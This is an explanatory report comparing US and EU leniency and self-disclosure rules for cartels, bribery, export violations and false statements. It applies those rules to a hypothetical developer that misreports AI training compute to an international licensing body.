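# Voluntary self-disclosure and leniency for correcting false statements to regulators

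## Leniency for self-disclosure and the problem of false licence statements

A leniency programme is an enforcement authority's published promise that an offender who reports its own offence and cooperates will receive a lower penalty, or none. Competition authorities run such programmes for cartels (groups of firms that secretly agree on prices), and prosecutors and trade regulators offer comparable terms to companies that have bribed foreign officials or broken export controls. Lawyers call the report a voluntary self-disclosure, provided the offender makes it before the authority knows of the violation or is about to learn of it. In an amnesty, the most generous version, the authority waives the whole penalty.

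Leniency for self-disclosure could also apply to companies that train advanced AI models. Some researchers want developers to obtain approval from an international body before they start their largest training runs. If a developer lied on its application, the body would have to decide whether to forgive it for later correcting the record. An amnesty might bring concealed runs to light, but it might mainly reward firms that lie first and confess when it suits them. No international body licenses training runs, so there is no direct evidence either way, and any answer has to draw on evidence from fields where authorities have already tried leniency.

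### What the authority gains and what it gives away

Authorities offer leniency for self-disclosure because they cannot detect every violation. The people who know most about a secret agreement or a falsified form are usually the people who made it, and a confession can supply facts that investigators would not have found.

Self-reporting also saves money. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added it to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which an authority checks only some people because checking everyone costs too much. They found that the authority spends nothing on finding people who have already come forward, and that those people benefit if they dislike risk, because they pay a smaller, certain sum instead of facing the chance of a large one. Their model takes the harm as given once someone commits the act, but many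 real violations continue, as when a cartel keeps overcharging or a faulty product stays on sale. In such cases, the authority can also use an early report to step in and prevent further harm.

Whether an offender takes the offer depends partly on its detection probability, meaning the chance that the authority discovers and proves the violation without the offender's help. Multiply that by the full penalty and the result is the expected penalty. For a firm with a one-in-five chance of a $100 million fine:

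0.20 × $100 million = $20 million

A firm that cares only about money will confess if the authority asks $15 million of firms that do, but not if it asks $30 million, because staying silent would then cost less.

Now suppose the authority encourages confessions by charging firms that confess only $5 million, and a firm stands to gain $10 million by breaking the rule. Without the programme, the firm would have complied, because the expected penalty of $20 million exceeds the gain. With it, the firm can break the rule, confess the next day, pay $5 million and keep the other $5 million. The lower penalty has made the offence profitable, yet the resulting confessions would make the programme look successful.

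Kaplow and Shavell avoid this by setting the reduced penalty equal to the expected penalty, or slightly below it, so that violators have a reason to confess and deterrence is essentially unchanged. In practice, this requires the authority to know its own detection probability, and an authority that deals with well-hidden violations has little idea how many it misses. Another safeguard is disgorgement, the surrender of the gain from a violation, separate from any fine. In the example, it would take back the $10 million and leave the firm $5 million worse off than if it had obeyed.

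### The violation and the statement that hides it

A false statement to a regulator often conceals other conduct, and the two can be separate offences. Kaplow and Shavell mention two examples from American law. Hit-and-run statutes generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident, whether or not the accident itself was an offence. A company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances can face fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release.

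A misstatement on a licence application (a false or materially incomplete statement, deliberate or not) may conceal a second offence. If the licensing body would have approved the training run had it known the truth, the misstatement is the whole offence. If it would have refused, the misstatement also conceals a run that should never have happened. An amnesty therefore has to specify whether it covers the run as well as the misstatement. A body could forgive the misstatement and still penalise the run, but that would give developers whose runs were forbidden little reason to come forward, and those are the developers it most wants to hear from.

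Intent also matters, but a wrong figure for compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, doesn't by itself show whether a firm meant to mislead. Compute is easy to miscount honestly. Engineers restart failed runs, extend promising ones and train finished models further for special purposes, and reasonable people could disagree about which of this work belongs in the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and distributed training across reporting boundaries as ways to get around a compute threshold. An honest firm could miscount in much the same places.

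A regulator wants honest firms to correct their errors quickly, and harsh penalties would discourage them from reporting those errors. But giving the same leniency to firms that lied encourages lying. The regulator also can't rely on a firm's confession to distinguish a mistake from a lie, since a firm that lied has every reason to call the lie a mistake.

### Three designs

Leniency for cartels makes members race to report, because a first-in rule gives full immunity only to the first offender to do so. Each member can prove the guilt of the rest, so each has to worry about its partners as well as the investigators. A fairly weak authority can get confessions because much of the pressure comes from the offenders themselves.

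A company that lied on a form may have no partner that could report it first, so the pressure to confess comes almost entirely from the chance of discovery. For such a company, an authority can publish a standing offer of a lower penalty for coming forward at any time before the authority finds out. Because the terms are public, a firm can count on the discount before it offends, as in the $5 million example. It can also wait to report until it has reason to think discovery is near, say because an auditor has just asked for the server logs. This is called a prompted disclosure. It saves the authority much less than an unprompted one, and offering the same discount for both encourages firms to stay silent until an auditor contacts them.

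The remaining design is an amnesty for past violations that opens for a fixed period, perhaps with a threat of tougher enforcement afterwards. Unlike a standing offer, an amnesty that nobody expected cannot have encouraged the offences it forgives. But a firm that has seen one amnesty may well expect another and hold out for it.

A concealed training run looks mostly like the single-offender problem, because a developer, unlike a price-fixer, does not need a rival's help to hide it. A race to report is still possible, since a cloud provider, a chip supplier or a disgruntled engineer might know enough to come forward.

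### Whether anyone licenses training runs

In a training run, computers adjust an AI model's internal numbers, often over weeks or months, to fit a very large body of data. Engineers measure the computation a run uses, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Nobody can observe those capabilities before the model exists, so the paper suggests using a very large amount of training compute as an initial way to identify frontier models. On this approach, a frontier training run is one that uses more compute than some threshold.

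Proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, which only a few companies could reach, and only once or twice a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require approval from 10²² FLOP, ten thousand times lower, and would ban all runs above 10²⁴, including those that a 10²⁶ rule would allow with a licence.

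Licensing of this kind remains a proposal. Anderljung and colleagues suggest licences for deploying frontier models widely, and potentially for developing them, as in aviation or drug manufacturing. They think only the highest-risk activities warrant licences, and they worry that premature rules could become hard to change and burden smaller firms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, surveyed eight detailed proposals relevant to international AI agreements and found that four of them include approval before training. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

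Governments made some progress towards an international AI body during 2026 but have not created one. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, but their job is to assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland proposed an institution that could set standards and help with verification. The Norwegian prime minister compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists 22 leaders who backed the call. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and the call is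 not binding and sets no thresholds.

Two months later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), described it more modestly as a call to begin discussions. The General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on AI on 15 December. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, it is not settled who would hold enforcement powers.

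The nearest thing to a licence so far came from one country and applied only to finished models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models or release them to any foreign person. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this a licensing regime in effect, and an arbitrary one. But Anthropic did not have to declare a planned training run and wait for permission.

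### A developer that misdescribes its runs

The rest of the argument therefore uses a hypothetical case. Suppose an international body requires approval for every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and sends inspectors to any run above 5 × 10²⁶. A developer applies for approval on a form that asks for the planned compute and a list of earlier runs above the approval threshold. The developer plans to use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP but writes 2 × 10²⁶, so no inspectors are sent. It also omits a run from the previous year, whose model its researchers still use every day. The body approves the application. Eight months later, after the new model is finished, a compliance officer discovers both false statements and asks the board whether to disclose them to the body.

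The story is plausible enough that people have already worried about it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a scheme for government approval of frontier models, identifies underreporting of planned compute as the main route to unapproved training.

A letter would let the body test the new model properly and find out what the omitted one can do. Anderljung and colleagues point out that models can do damage before any public release, because thieves can steal them and companies use them internally. The value of a correction therefore probably falls with each month of delay. The developer has already gained a finished model and perhaps a few months' lead on its rivals. A regulator could order it to delete the model, but it is much less clear how a company would give up its lead.

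The developer's two falsehoods also carry different risks of discovery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking declared uses of compute from checking that there are no undeclared ones. The understated run falls under the first task. The body knows the run exists and whom to ask about it, and could in principle rerun parts of the declared work to check the figures. Koopmanschap and Barten count such audits among the tools for catching false declarations after they are made. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the jurisdictions it reviews has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute or to establish that developers have disclosed the relevant runs, so these audits would first have to be developed.

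To catch an omitted run, the body must discover a computation that nobody mentioned. *Certified Safe* treats this as a fairly minor difficulty, arguing that only a few data centres can train frontier models and that American ones already had to report their location and capacity to the federal government. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing two years later, consider hidden capacity the hardest part of the problem. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites and located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner, but knowing the owner does not reveal where the chips are or what they are computing. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

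If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (an assumption, but a reasonable one for an H100), a site with 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under ten months. So a developer could plausibly finish a run at the licensing threshold in a building that satellites might overlook. The developer's expected penalty for leaving that run off the form would be low, and only a very generous amnesty would make confession worthwhile. But a more generous amnesty also reduces the next applicant's risk in leaving a run out.

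## What the US and EU programmes offer for cartels, bribery and export violations

The United States and the European Union publish fairly detailed terms for self-reporting, which vary considerably by offence. The first cartel member to report to the US or EU competition authority can avoid that authority's penalty entirely. A company that reports an illegal export to the US Commerce Department gets a lower starting figure for its fine but no promise about criminal charges.

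### Cartels in the United States

The Antitrust Division, which prosecutes cartels for the US Justice Department, has run its present programme since August 1993. A 1978 policy had left immunity to the prosecutors' discretion. The 1993 revision made immunity automatic for a company that met the conditions before an investigation began, and opened a second route for companies that came forward later. The Division did not change the policy again until April 2022, as Price and Burnham note in *Antitrust Division Updates* (2022).

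The current terms are in the Justice Department's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the manual that federal prosecutors follow. The first route, Type A, is for a company that reports before the Division has opened an investigation. It has six conditions:

- The Division has not heard about the cartel from anyone else.
- The company reported promptly once it discovered the cartel.
- It confesses candidly and completely, as a company. Separate confessions by individual employees are not enough.
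- It cooperates fully throughout the investigation.
- It uses its best efforts to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme.
- It did not coerce anyone into taking part and clearly was not the leader or originator.

The other route, Type B, is for companies that do not qualify for Type A, usually because the Division already has a tip or an open investigation. Most of the conditions are the same, but the Division must not yet have evidence likely to convict the applicant, and the Division alone decides whether it has such evidence. The applicant must also be the first to qualify, and granting it leniency must not be unfair to others, given its role in the violation, its criminal record and when it came forward.

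Even a prompted disclosure can earn full immunity from criminal charges. This is generous, but the Division benefits because a late confession can still help convict the other cartel members. A developer that wrote a false compute figure on its own form would have no one else to implicate.

Type A also protects current directors, officers and employees who cooperate, whereas under Type B the Division decides whether to protect them. This protection matters because the people who decide whether a company confesses may be at risk, and the Division typically seeks prison terms for individuals convicted of antitrust crimes. An individual can also apply alone before an investigation begins, on much the same terms as a company.

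A company that has just found signs of a cartel rarely knows all the facts, and a rival could report first while the company is still investigating. The Division therefore lets the company reserve its place in line with a marker. To get one, the company must say that it has found information suggesting a criminal antitrust violation, describe the conduct in general terms, specify the industry or product, and identify itself. While it holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same cartel.

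Once the company has supplied enough information, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. The final letter normally comes only after the investigation and any resulting prosecutions end, so a company may depend on the conditional letter for years. According to the Justice Department's *Leniency Policy*, the Division reviews each application under the version of the policy in force when the applicant received its marker, so the company knows which rules apply.

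The US has required companies seeking cartel leniency to report promptly only since 2022. The earlier policy required a company to end its part in the cartel promptly, according to JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' commentary. A company could therefore discover a cartel, withdraw from it, say nothing, and apply years later if an investigation looked likely. Jonathan Kanter, who then headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that companies that kept quiet hoping to escape notice did not deserve leniency.

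The policy sets no deadline in days. In its published answers to common questions, the Division counts from when the board or the company's lawyers first learn of the conduct. A company whose sales managers have fixed prices for a decade can therefore still be on time if it acts quickly once the board or the lawyers find out.

Of all the terms in these programmes, this one most directly addresses firms that lie and then confess when it suits them. If it applied to licence applications, a developer whose board learned of a false figure last week would qualify, but one whose lawyers knew the figure was false when they filed it would not. The licensing body would have to find out who knew what and when, though, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

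A company that reports but does not meet the conditions is not eligible for a declination, a prosecutor's decision not to charge it despite evidence of an offence. The second cartel member to come forward generally has to negotiate a guilty plea and hope for a lower fine in return for its help.

A company seeking leniency may now have to report before its own employees do, as well as before its rivals. The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division recently began paying whistleblowers, and Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) describes the first reward, $1 million to someone whose information led to criminal charges over rigged bids. Daniel Glad, the Division's lead criminal prosecutor, warned that if an employee reports first, the company's chance of leniency can quickly disappear.

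Customers can still sue a company that has immunity from prosecution. Victims of a cartel can normally sue in US courts for three times their loss, and they can recover the whole amount from any one member. Under a 2004 statute, since made permanent, a leniency recipient that helps the plaintiffs owes only the actual loss on its own sales. If a cartel overcharged its customers by $100 million, of which $20 million came from the applicant's sales, the applicant's maximum liability falls from $300 million to $20 million. That reduction may be worth more to the applicant than the criminal fine it avoids, but by confessing it still risks owing $20 million for conduct that might never have been discovered.

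### Cartels in the European Union

The European Commission fines companies for cartels but does not punish individuals, although some member states do. It has offered leniency since 1996, and the current terms come from a 2006 notice, according to the Commission's *Leniency*.

The first company to report a cartel to the European Commission pays no fine if its evidence allows the Commission either to carry out targeted inspections or to prove an infringement that it could not yet prove. In return, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022), the company must cooperate fully and quickly throughout the procedure. It must also leave the cartel, unless the Commission wants it to appear to stay in so that the other members do not become suspicious before the inspections. It must not have destroyed, falsified or hidden evidence, or told the other members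 that it planned to apply.

These conditions do not require a company to report promptly after discovery, so the Commission relies on the advantage of applying before other cartel members to make companies hurry. It also treats ringleaders more leniently than the American policy does. A company loses its chance of immunity only if it coerced others to join or stay in the cartel, and the Commission has never rejected an applicant on that ground. The American policy also excludes a company that clearly led or started the cartel.

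Before a company commits itself, its lawyers can ask the Commission, without naming the company, whether the conduct would count as a secret cartel. They can also ask whether immunity is still available, but then they must name the product and promise that their client will apply at once if it is. The company can also submit a hypothetical application, which describes the evidence in detail but leaves out the names. If the Commission finds the description sufficient and the evidence later matches it, the company receives immunity. The Commission also grants markers, which generally last a month, although it may allow longer for an international cartel.

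Companies that arrive too late for immunity can still get a reduced fine if their evidence adds significantly to what the Commission already has. The first of them gets 30 to 50 percent off, the next 20 to 30 percent, and any others up to 20 percent. In cartel decisions up to September 2022 under its current fining guidelines, the Commission gave 74 percent of companies in the top band at least 40 percent off.

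EU law caps a fine at 10 percent of a company's turnover, and the Commission applies the leniency reduction after the cap. If a company has turnover of €1 billion and an uncapped fine of €300 million, the cap brings the fine down to €100 million, and a 40 percent reduction then leaves €60 million. If the Commission applied the reduction first, the fine would fall to €180 million and the cap would then bring it down to €100 million, which is what the company would have paid without cooperating.

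The Commission also has to encourage a company that admits part of an offence to admit the rest. Suppose the Commission knows that a cartel ran for three years, and a member seeking a reduced fine has documents proving that it ran for eight. Handing them over would ordinarily raise that member's fine. Under partial immunity, as the Commission calls it, the Commission ignores the extra five years when it fines the company that first supplied compelling evidence of them. The developer with two false statements on its form would face a similar choice. Without similar protection, it might correct the understated compute figure, which an audit could expose anyway, but not disclose the omitted run.

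Companies that hold something back sometimes lose their leniency. The Commission has withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from the Italian tobacco company Deltafina, which had told other cartel members about its application. According to Morrison Foerster, the construction group Strabag had received a reduced fine of €45.37 million under Austria's own national programme, but evidence then emerged of collusion on three more projects that it had not disclosed. The courts reopened the case, and Strabag agreed to pay €146 million.

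In Europe too, victims can still sue a company that receives immunity. The company owes compensation to its own direct and indirect customers, but must pay other victims only if they cannot recover in full from the rest of the cartel. Claimants cannot obtain its leniency statement through the courts of EU countries, though this protection does not cover documents that existed before the statement, such as notes of cartel meetings.

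The remaining exposure can discourage reporting. According to the European Commission, some companies may keep quiet about a cartel that has ended because the five-year limit for opening an investigation is close and a confession would invite damages claims. The United Kingdom's competition authority has proposed full immunity from private damages for the first applicant. The Commission firmly opposes this, according to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026). Full immunity would make confessing more attractive, but it would take a source of compensation away from the victims.

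From 2006 to 2022, the EU's leniency programme saved companies about €16 billion in cartel fines, while the Commission imposed about €15 billion. Without leniency, the Commission would not necessarily have collected the combined €31 billion, because it might never have found some of those cartels.

### Bribery and most other corporate crime

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) makes it a crime for companies with certain ties to the United States to bribe foreign officials. In April 2016 the Justice Department's fraud prosecutors began a one-year pilot programme for companies that had broken it. A company that came forward voluntarily, cooperated and fixed the underlying problems could get up to 50 percent off the bottom of the fine range in the federal sentencing guidelines, and prosecutors would consider not charging it. A company that cooperated fully but had not come forward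 could get at most 25 percent off.

The department made the arrangement permanent in November 2017 and added a presumption that it would decline to prosecute companies that met every condition. It later extended the policy to other cases handled by its Criminal Division. In May 2025 the Division replaced the presumption with a commitment to decline, which gave companies more certainty about how it would treat them if they confessed.

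On 10 March 2026 the US Department of Justice adopted its first department-wide policy on corporate crime, which Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* contrasts with the narrower 2025 version. According to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, the new policy builds on the revisions of May 2025 and supersedes the separate policies of the department's divisions. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes an exception for the Antitrust Division's enforcement of the main antitrust statutes, so cartels remain under their own programme.

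Under the 2025 terms, a disclosure counted as voluntary if it met five conditions:

- The company disclosed the misconduct to the Criminal Division in good faith.
- The department did not already know about it.
- The company had no existing duty to disclose it to the department.
- Neither exposure nor a government investigation was imminent.
- The company reported reasonably promptly after learning of the misconduct, and could prove that it had.

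Under the 2026 policy, companies should report to the appropriate part of the department. A good-faith report to the wrong part still counts, according to JD Supra's *One Policy For All*.

The Justice Department does not count a disclosure as voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it. This condition could cause trouble in a licensing scheme, because a licensing body would very likely require developers to correct any errors they found in their applications. If it also copied the Justice Department's test, no correction would count as voluntary. The body would have to drop the condition or treat the duty to correct separately.

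A company that meets the test, cooperates and fixes the problem receives a declination unless there are aggravating circumstances. Under the 2025 terms, these included an especially serious offence, misconduct that was egregious or widespread within the company, severe harm, and a criminal penalty or settlement for similar conduct in the previous five years. Prosecutors could still decline to charge if the disclosure and cooperation outweighed these circumstances. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that under the 2026 version, prosecutors look more broadly at repeat offending.

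Under the 2025 terms, a company that received a declination still had to surrender its gain from the offence (disgorgement) and compensate victims, and the department published the decision.

A company's report would normally earn no credit for being voluntary if an employee had already told the department about the misconduct. The policy's 120-day rule makes an exception when the employee reports both to the company and to the department. Even if the employee reached the prosecutors first, the company can still qualify for a declination if it reports as soon as it reasonably can, and no later than 120 days after the internal report.

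The 120 days are therefore an outer limit for one situation, and a company that used all of them without good reason could still be too late. The rule gives a board time to investigate a complaint before deciding what to do, and it encourages employees to raise concerns internally without the company losing its chance of leniency. Cartel applicants have no equivalent grace period, which explains Glad's warning.

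Some companies come forward in good faith but fail to meet a condition, for example because they took too long, or have aggravating circumstances that rule out a declination. The department calls these cases near misses and offers the companies a non-prosecution agreement, in which the company agrees to make payments and take on duties and the prosecutor agrees not to charge it. According to *DOJ Unifies Corporate Self-Disclosure Policy Across the Department*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the agreement lasts less than three years and takes 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the guideline fine. The company also avoids a monitor, an outside expert who checks its compliance at the company's expense. If the low end were $100 million, the fine would be $25 million to $50 million.

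The 2025 version fixed the near-miss reduction at 75 percent. The new range lets prosecutors treat a company that was a few weeks late differently from one that waited a year, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict. Companies that qualify for neither a declination nor a near-miss agreement fall into the last of the policy's three tiers, where prosecutors have more discretion. Under the 2025 terms, the reduction in this tier could not exceed 50 percent.

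### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, is the main US regulator for exporters of sensitive goods and technology. Its rules on self-reporting are in section 764.5 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (15 CFR 764.5). Any person or company that believes it may have broken the export rules, or the terms of an export licence, can report to the bureau's enforcement office. A company's senior management must authorise its report. A report counts as voluntary only if it arrives before the bureau or any other US agency has learned substantially the same information from another source and begun an inquiry.

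How much a company must disclose depends on how serious the violation is. For minor or technical violations, a short account is enough, and the company can combine several violations in one quarterly report. The bureau aims to close these cases within 60 days, with a warning letter or no action. For a significant violation, the company sends an initial notice and then has 180 days to deliver a full account, with supporting documents, of what happened, why, and who took part. The bureau recommends that the company review its previous five years of exports and requires it to certify that its statements are true to the best of its knowledge.

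The initial notice works somewhat like a cartel marker, since it fixes the date of the disclosure while the company investigates. But it does not shut anyone else out, because the programme has no first-in rule.

Reporting a violation also does not make it legal. Export rules generally forbid anyone to service, finance or otherwise deal with an item they know was exported illegally. A company that has reported its own illegal export has that knowledge, so it needs the bureau's permission even to repair the item. A licensing body for AI might use a similar rule to stop a developer from using the model from an omitted run while it decides how to respond.

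In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it treats companies that do not disclose violations. Its *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) revised the self-disclosure rules and added a policy that officials had announced the year before. Under the current text, *Voluntary self-disclosure*, disclosure reduces the sanction, and a company's deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation increases it. The decision is deliberate if the company uncovers such a violation and chooses not to report it. This does not cover a company that never found the violation, so the rule might give a cautious board a reason not to look.

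The same 2024 rule simplified the base penalty, the figure officials start from before adjusting for other factors. It depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is egregious, which officials judge mainly by intent, awareness and harm. Without disclosure, the base penalty is up to the full value of the transaction in an ordinary case and up to the statutory maximum in an egregious one. Disclosure halves both limits. The statutory maximum for each violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

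For an illegal export worth $2 million, the upper limits are:

| | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $1 million | $2 million |
| Egregious case | $2 million | $4 million |

An egregious violation that the company reports therefore has the same upper limit as an ordinary one that it hides.

Halving the penalty is a weak incentive when detection is unlikely. If the company in an ordinary case has a one-in-five chance of being caught, its expected penalty is $400,000 if it stays silent and $1 million if it confesses. Even if officials treated its silence as a reason to call the case egregious, the expected penalty for staying silent would rise only to $800,000. On these figures, a company that cared only about the fine would stay silent. In practice the choice is less clear-cut, because officials can set the penalty well below these limits and the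 bureau can take away a company's right to export. But a discount of this size will mostly attract companies that expect to be caught or have other reasons to come forward.

Those reasons may include the risk of criminal charges. Wilful export violations are crimes, and the bureau can refer a case to the Justice Department even after a voluntary report. It tells prosecutors that the company came forward, but they decide how much credit to give for that. Under the 2026 policy, a good-faith report to the wrong part of the Justice Department still qualifies, but the bureau is part of the Commerce Department. An earlier policy of the Justice Department's National Security Division, which handles export crimes, expressly denied voluntary-disclosure credit to companies that reported potentially wilful violations only to a regulator.

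A company that reports only to Commerce therefore risks failing the test, because Commerce may pass the report to prosecutors before the company approaches them. If the violation may have been wilful, reporting to both departments at about the same time is safer, even though this invites prosecutors to examine what may turn out to be an honest mistake.

An international AI body would have a more serious version of this problem. It could forgive a false statement on one of its own forms, but a national prosecutor might still treat it as fraud. Unless member governments agreed to honour the amnesty, a developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise against using it.

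### The terms side by side

The last row of the table lists the costs that a company can still face after a successful report.

| | US cartel policy | EU cartel notice | Justice Department policy of March 2026 | US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Companies and individuals; only the first company gets immunity | Any cartel member; only the first gets immunity | Companies, whether or not others have reported | Any person or company |
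| Timing | Promptly after discovery | No set deadline; order of arrival matters | Reasonably promptly; up to 120 days after an internal whistleblower report | Before a US agency knows and begins an inquiry; full account of significant violations within 180 days |
| Reports after an investigation begins | Immunity possible if the evidence is still weak | Immunity possible if the Commission lacks proof; otherwise a reduction | Generally not voluntary, apart from the whistleblower exception | Not voluntary if the inquiry concerns the same information |
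| What the company provides | Corporate confession, evidence and continuing cooperation | Evidence for inspections or proof, and continuing cooperation | Facts, cooperation and repair of the underlying problems | Account of the violation, documents and a certification |
| Best result | No criminal charges for the company or, under Type A, for cooperating staff | No fine | Declination | No action or a warning letter for minor violations; base penalty halved for others |
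| Result for a late or imperfect report | No declination; usually a negotiated plea | 30–50, 20–30 or up to 20 percent off | Near miss: 50–75 percent off, term under three years, no monitor | Ordinary base penalty; officials can still credit cooperation |
| What the company may still face | Restitution and private damages | Private damages, mainly to its own customers | Disgorgement and compensation for victims | Remaining penalty and possible criminal charges |

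## Rules written for correcting a false statement

The programmes for cartels, bribery and export violations mostly forgive conduct. A smaller set of rules deals with the false statement itself, and each has to separate a correction that counts from one that comes too late. They come from fields as different as perjury and nuclear power, but the same four tests keep recurring:

- Intent: whether the person knew the statement was false.
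- Reliance: whether the authority has already acted on it.
- Prompting: whether the person had reason to think that discovery was near.
- Completeness: whether the correction gives the whole truth.

A correction can pass one test and fail another, so much depends on which of them an authority applies.

### Taking back false testimony

In September 1930, a US Senate subcommittee was investigating campaign spending in Nebraska. A man who had tried to enter the Republican primary swore to the subcommittee that nobody had given him money. The next day he heard another witness testify, asked to return to the stand, and admitted that this witness had given him $50 and a $500 bond. A jury convicted him of perjury. He appealed, arguing that he had corrected his testimony before the hearing ended.

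In *United States v. Norris* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a witness who retracts false testimony is still guilty of perjury, because the crime is complete once the witness makes the false statement. The Court also reasoned that a right to retract would encourage lying, since a witness could benefit from the lie if nobody discovered it and take it back to escape punishment if somebody did. An amnesty for false licence statements could encourage lying for the same reason.

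In 1970, Congress created a recantation defence for witnesses in federal courts and before grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring criminal charges. Under the wording of section 1623(d) of title 18 of the US Code, prosecutors cannot use that section against a witness who admits a lie in the same continuous proceeding if either the lie has not substantially affected the proceeding or it has not become clear that the lie has been or will be exposed. The witness must admit the lie unambiguously. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes*, a request to clarify or supplement the testimony is not enough.

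The two conditions are a reliance test and a prompting test, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a witness has to pass both. In the Eighth Circuit case *United States v. Smith* (1994), a grand jury asked Sherry Smith about a Corvette her boyfriend had bought. She testified that she had put $3,000 of her savings towards it. After reviewing her bank records during a 38-minute break, she admitted that the $2,400 she had deposited after the purchase was his. The trial judge did not allow her the defence because prosecutors already had the records.

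The appeals court sent the case back, holding that the word "or" means passing either test is enough. It also corrected the judge's version of the prompting test. That test depends on whether a person in Smith's position would have seen that exposure was coming, and the evidence in the government's files is not enough to decide that.

Every other federal appeals court that had addressed the question read "or" as "and", including the Second Circuit in *United States v. Fornaro*. The District of Columbia Circuit had argued in 1979 that Congress could not have meant to protect a witness who lies, learns he has been found out, and only then grudgingly recants. The Eighth Circuit conceded that the stricter reading might give witnesses a stronger reason to tell the truth from the start, but it thought the wording of the statute did not allow that reading.

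The choice between the two readings would matter a great deal for AI licences. The hypothetical developer that understated its planned compute was approved because of the false figure, and eight months later nobody suspects the figure was false. Under the majority reading, its correction comes too late because the licensing body has already relied on the figure. The same would be true of almost every developer that got a licence by concealing a run. Under the Eighth Circuit's reading, the correction still counts, but so would one from a developer that lied, faced an inspector's questions while its application was pending, and retracted just before the decision.

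A licensing body could keep the prompting test and drop the reliance test. That would protect a correction made after approval but not one made under questioning. However, it would not stop a developer from planning to correct the record as soon as its model is finished.

A witness who meets the conditions is protected only from charges under section 1623. Section 1621, an older and more general perjury statute, has no recantation defence, and a retraction matters there only as evidence of whether the witness meant to lie. In *United States v. Sherman* (1998), prosecutors charged a witness under section 1621. The trial judge dismissed the case because the choice of statute deprived the witness of the recantation defence, but the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal.

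### False statements on government forms

In the United States, the more relevant law for a licence application is section 1001 of title 18, the general false statement statute, because an application is not testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018) explains that the statute covers material false statements in matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It contains no recantation defence, and courts have declined to add one.

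In *United States v. Kishk*, a man who had misled FBI agents argued that he had eventually told them, before anyone charged him, the true reason he came to the United States, which was to take flying lessons. The court replied that recanting a false statement does not make it less false, citing the First Circuit's *United States v. Sebaggala* (2001), which involved false customs forms. The Fifth Circuit described a similar case in which a traveller named Rodriguez asked for a second chance to fill in a currency form and declared $500,000, but a trial judge still convicted him under section 1001.

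Someone who corrects an honest mistake is in a better position than someone who lied, because prosecutors have to prove that the person knew the statement was false, and a quick correction is some evidence of a mistake. A developer that miscounted its compute and told the agency the next week would have little to fear from section 1001, while a developer that lied would depend on the prosecutor's leniency, however early it came forward.

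### Statements that have to stay true

US export rules cover statements that were true when made but later became false. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats everything an exporter tells it as continuing in effect. Under 15 CFR 764.2(g), set out in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the exporter must notify the bureau in writing of any change in a material fact or intention, immediately on receiving information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to the change.

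This rule is useful for training runs because it includes the word "intention", which covers a developer's statement of how much compute it plans to use. Suppose a developer honestly plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and decides halfway through to triple that amount. Although its form was accurate when filed, a duty to update would require the developer to write to the licensing body as soon as it changed its plans, while inspectors could still visit the run.

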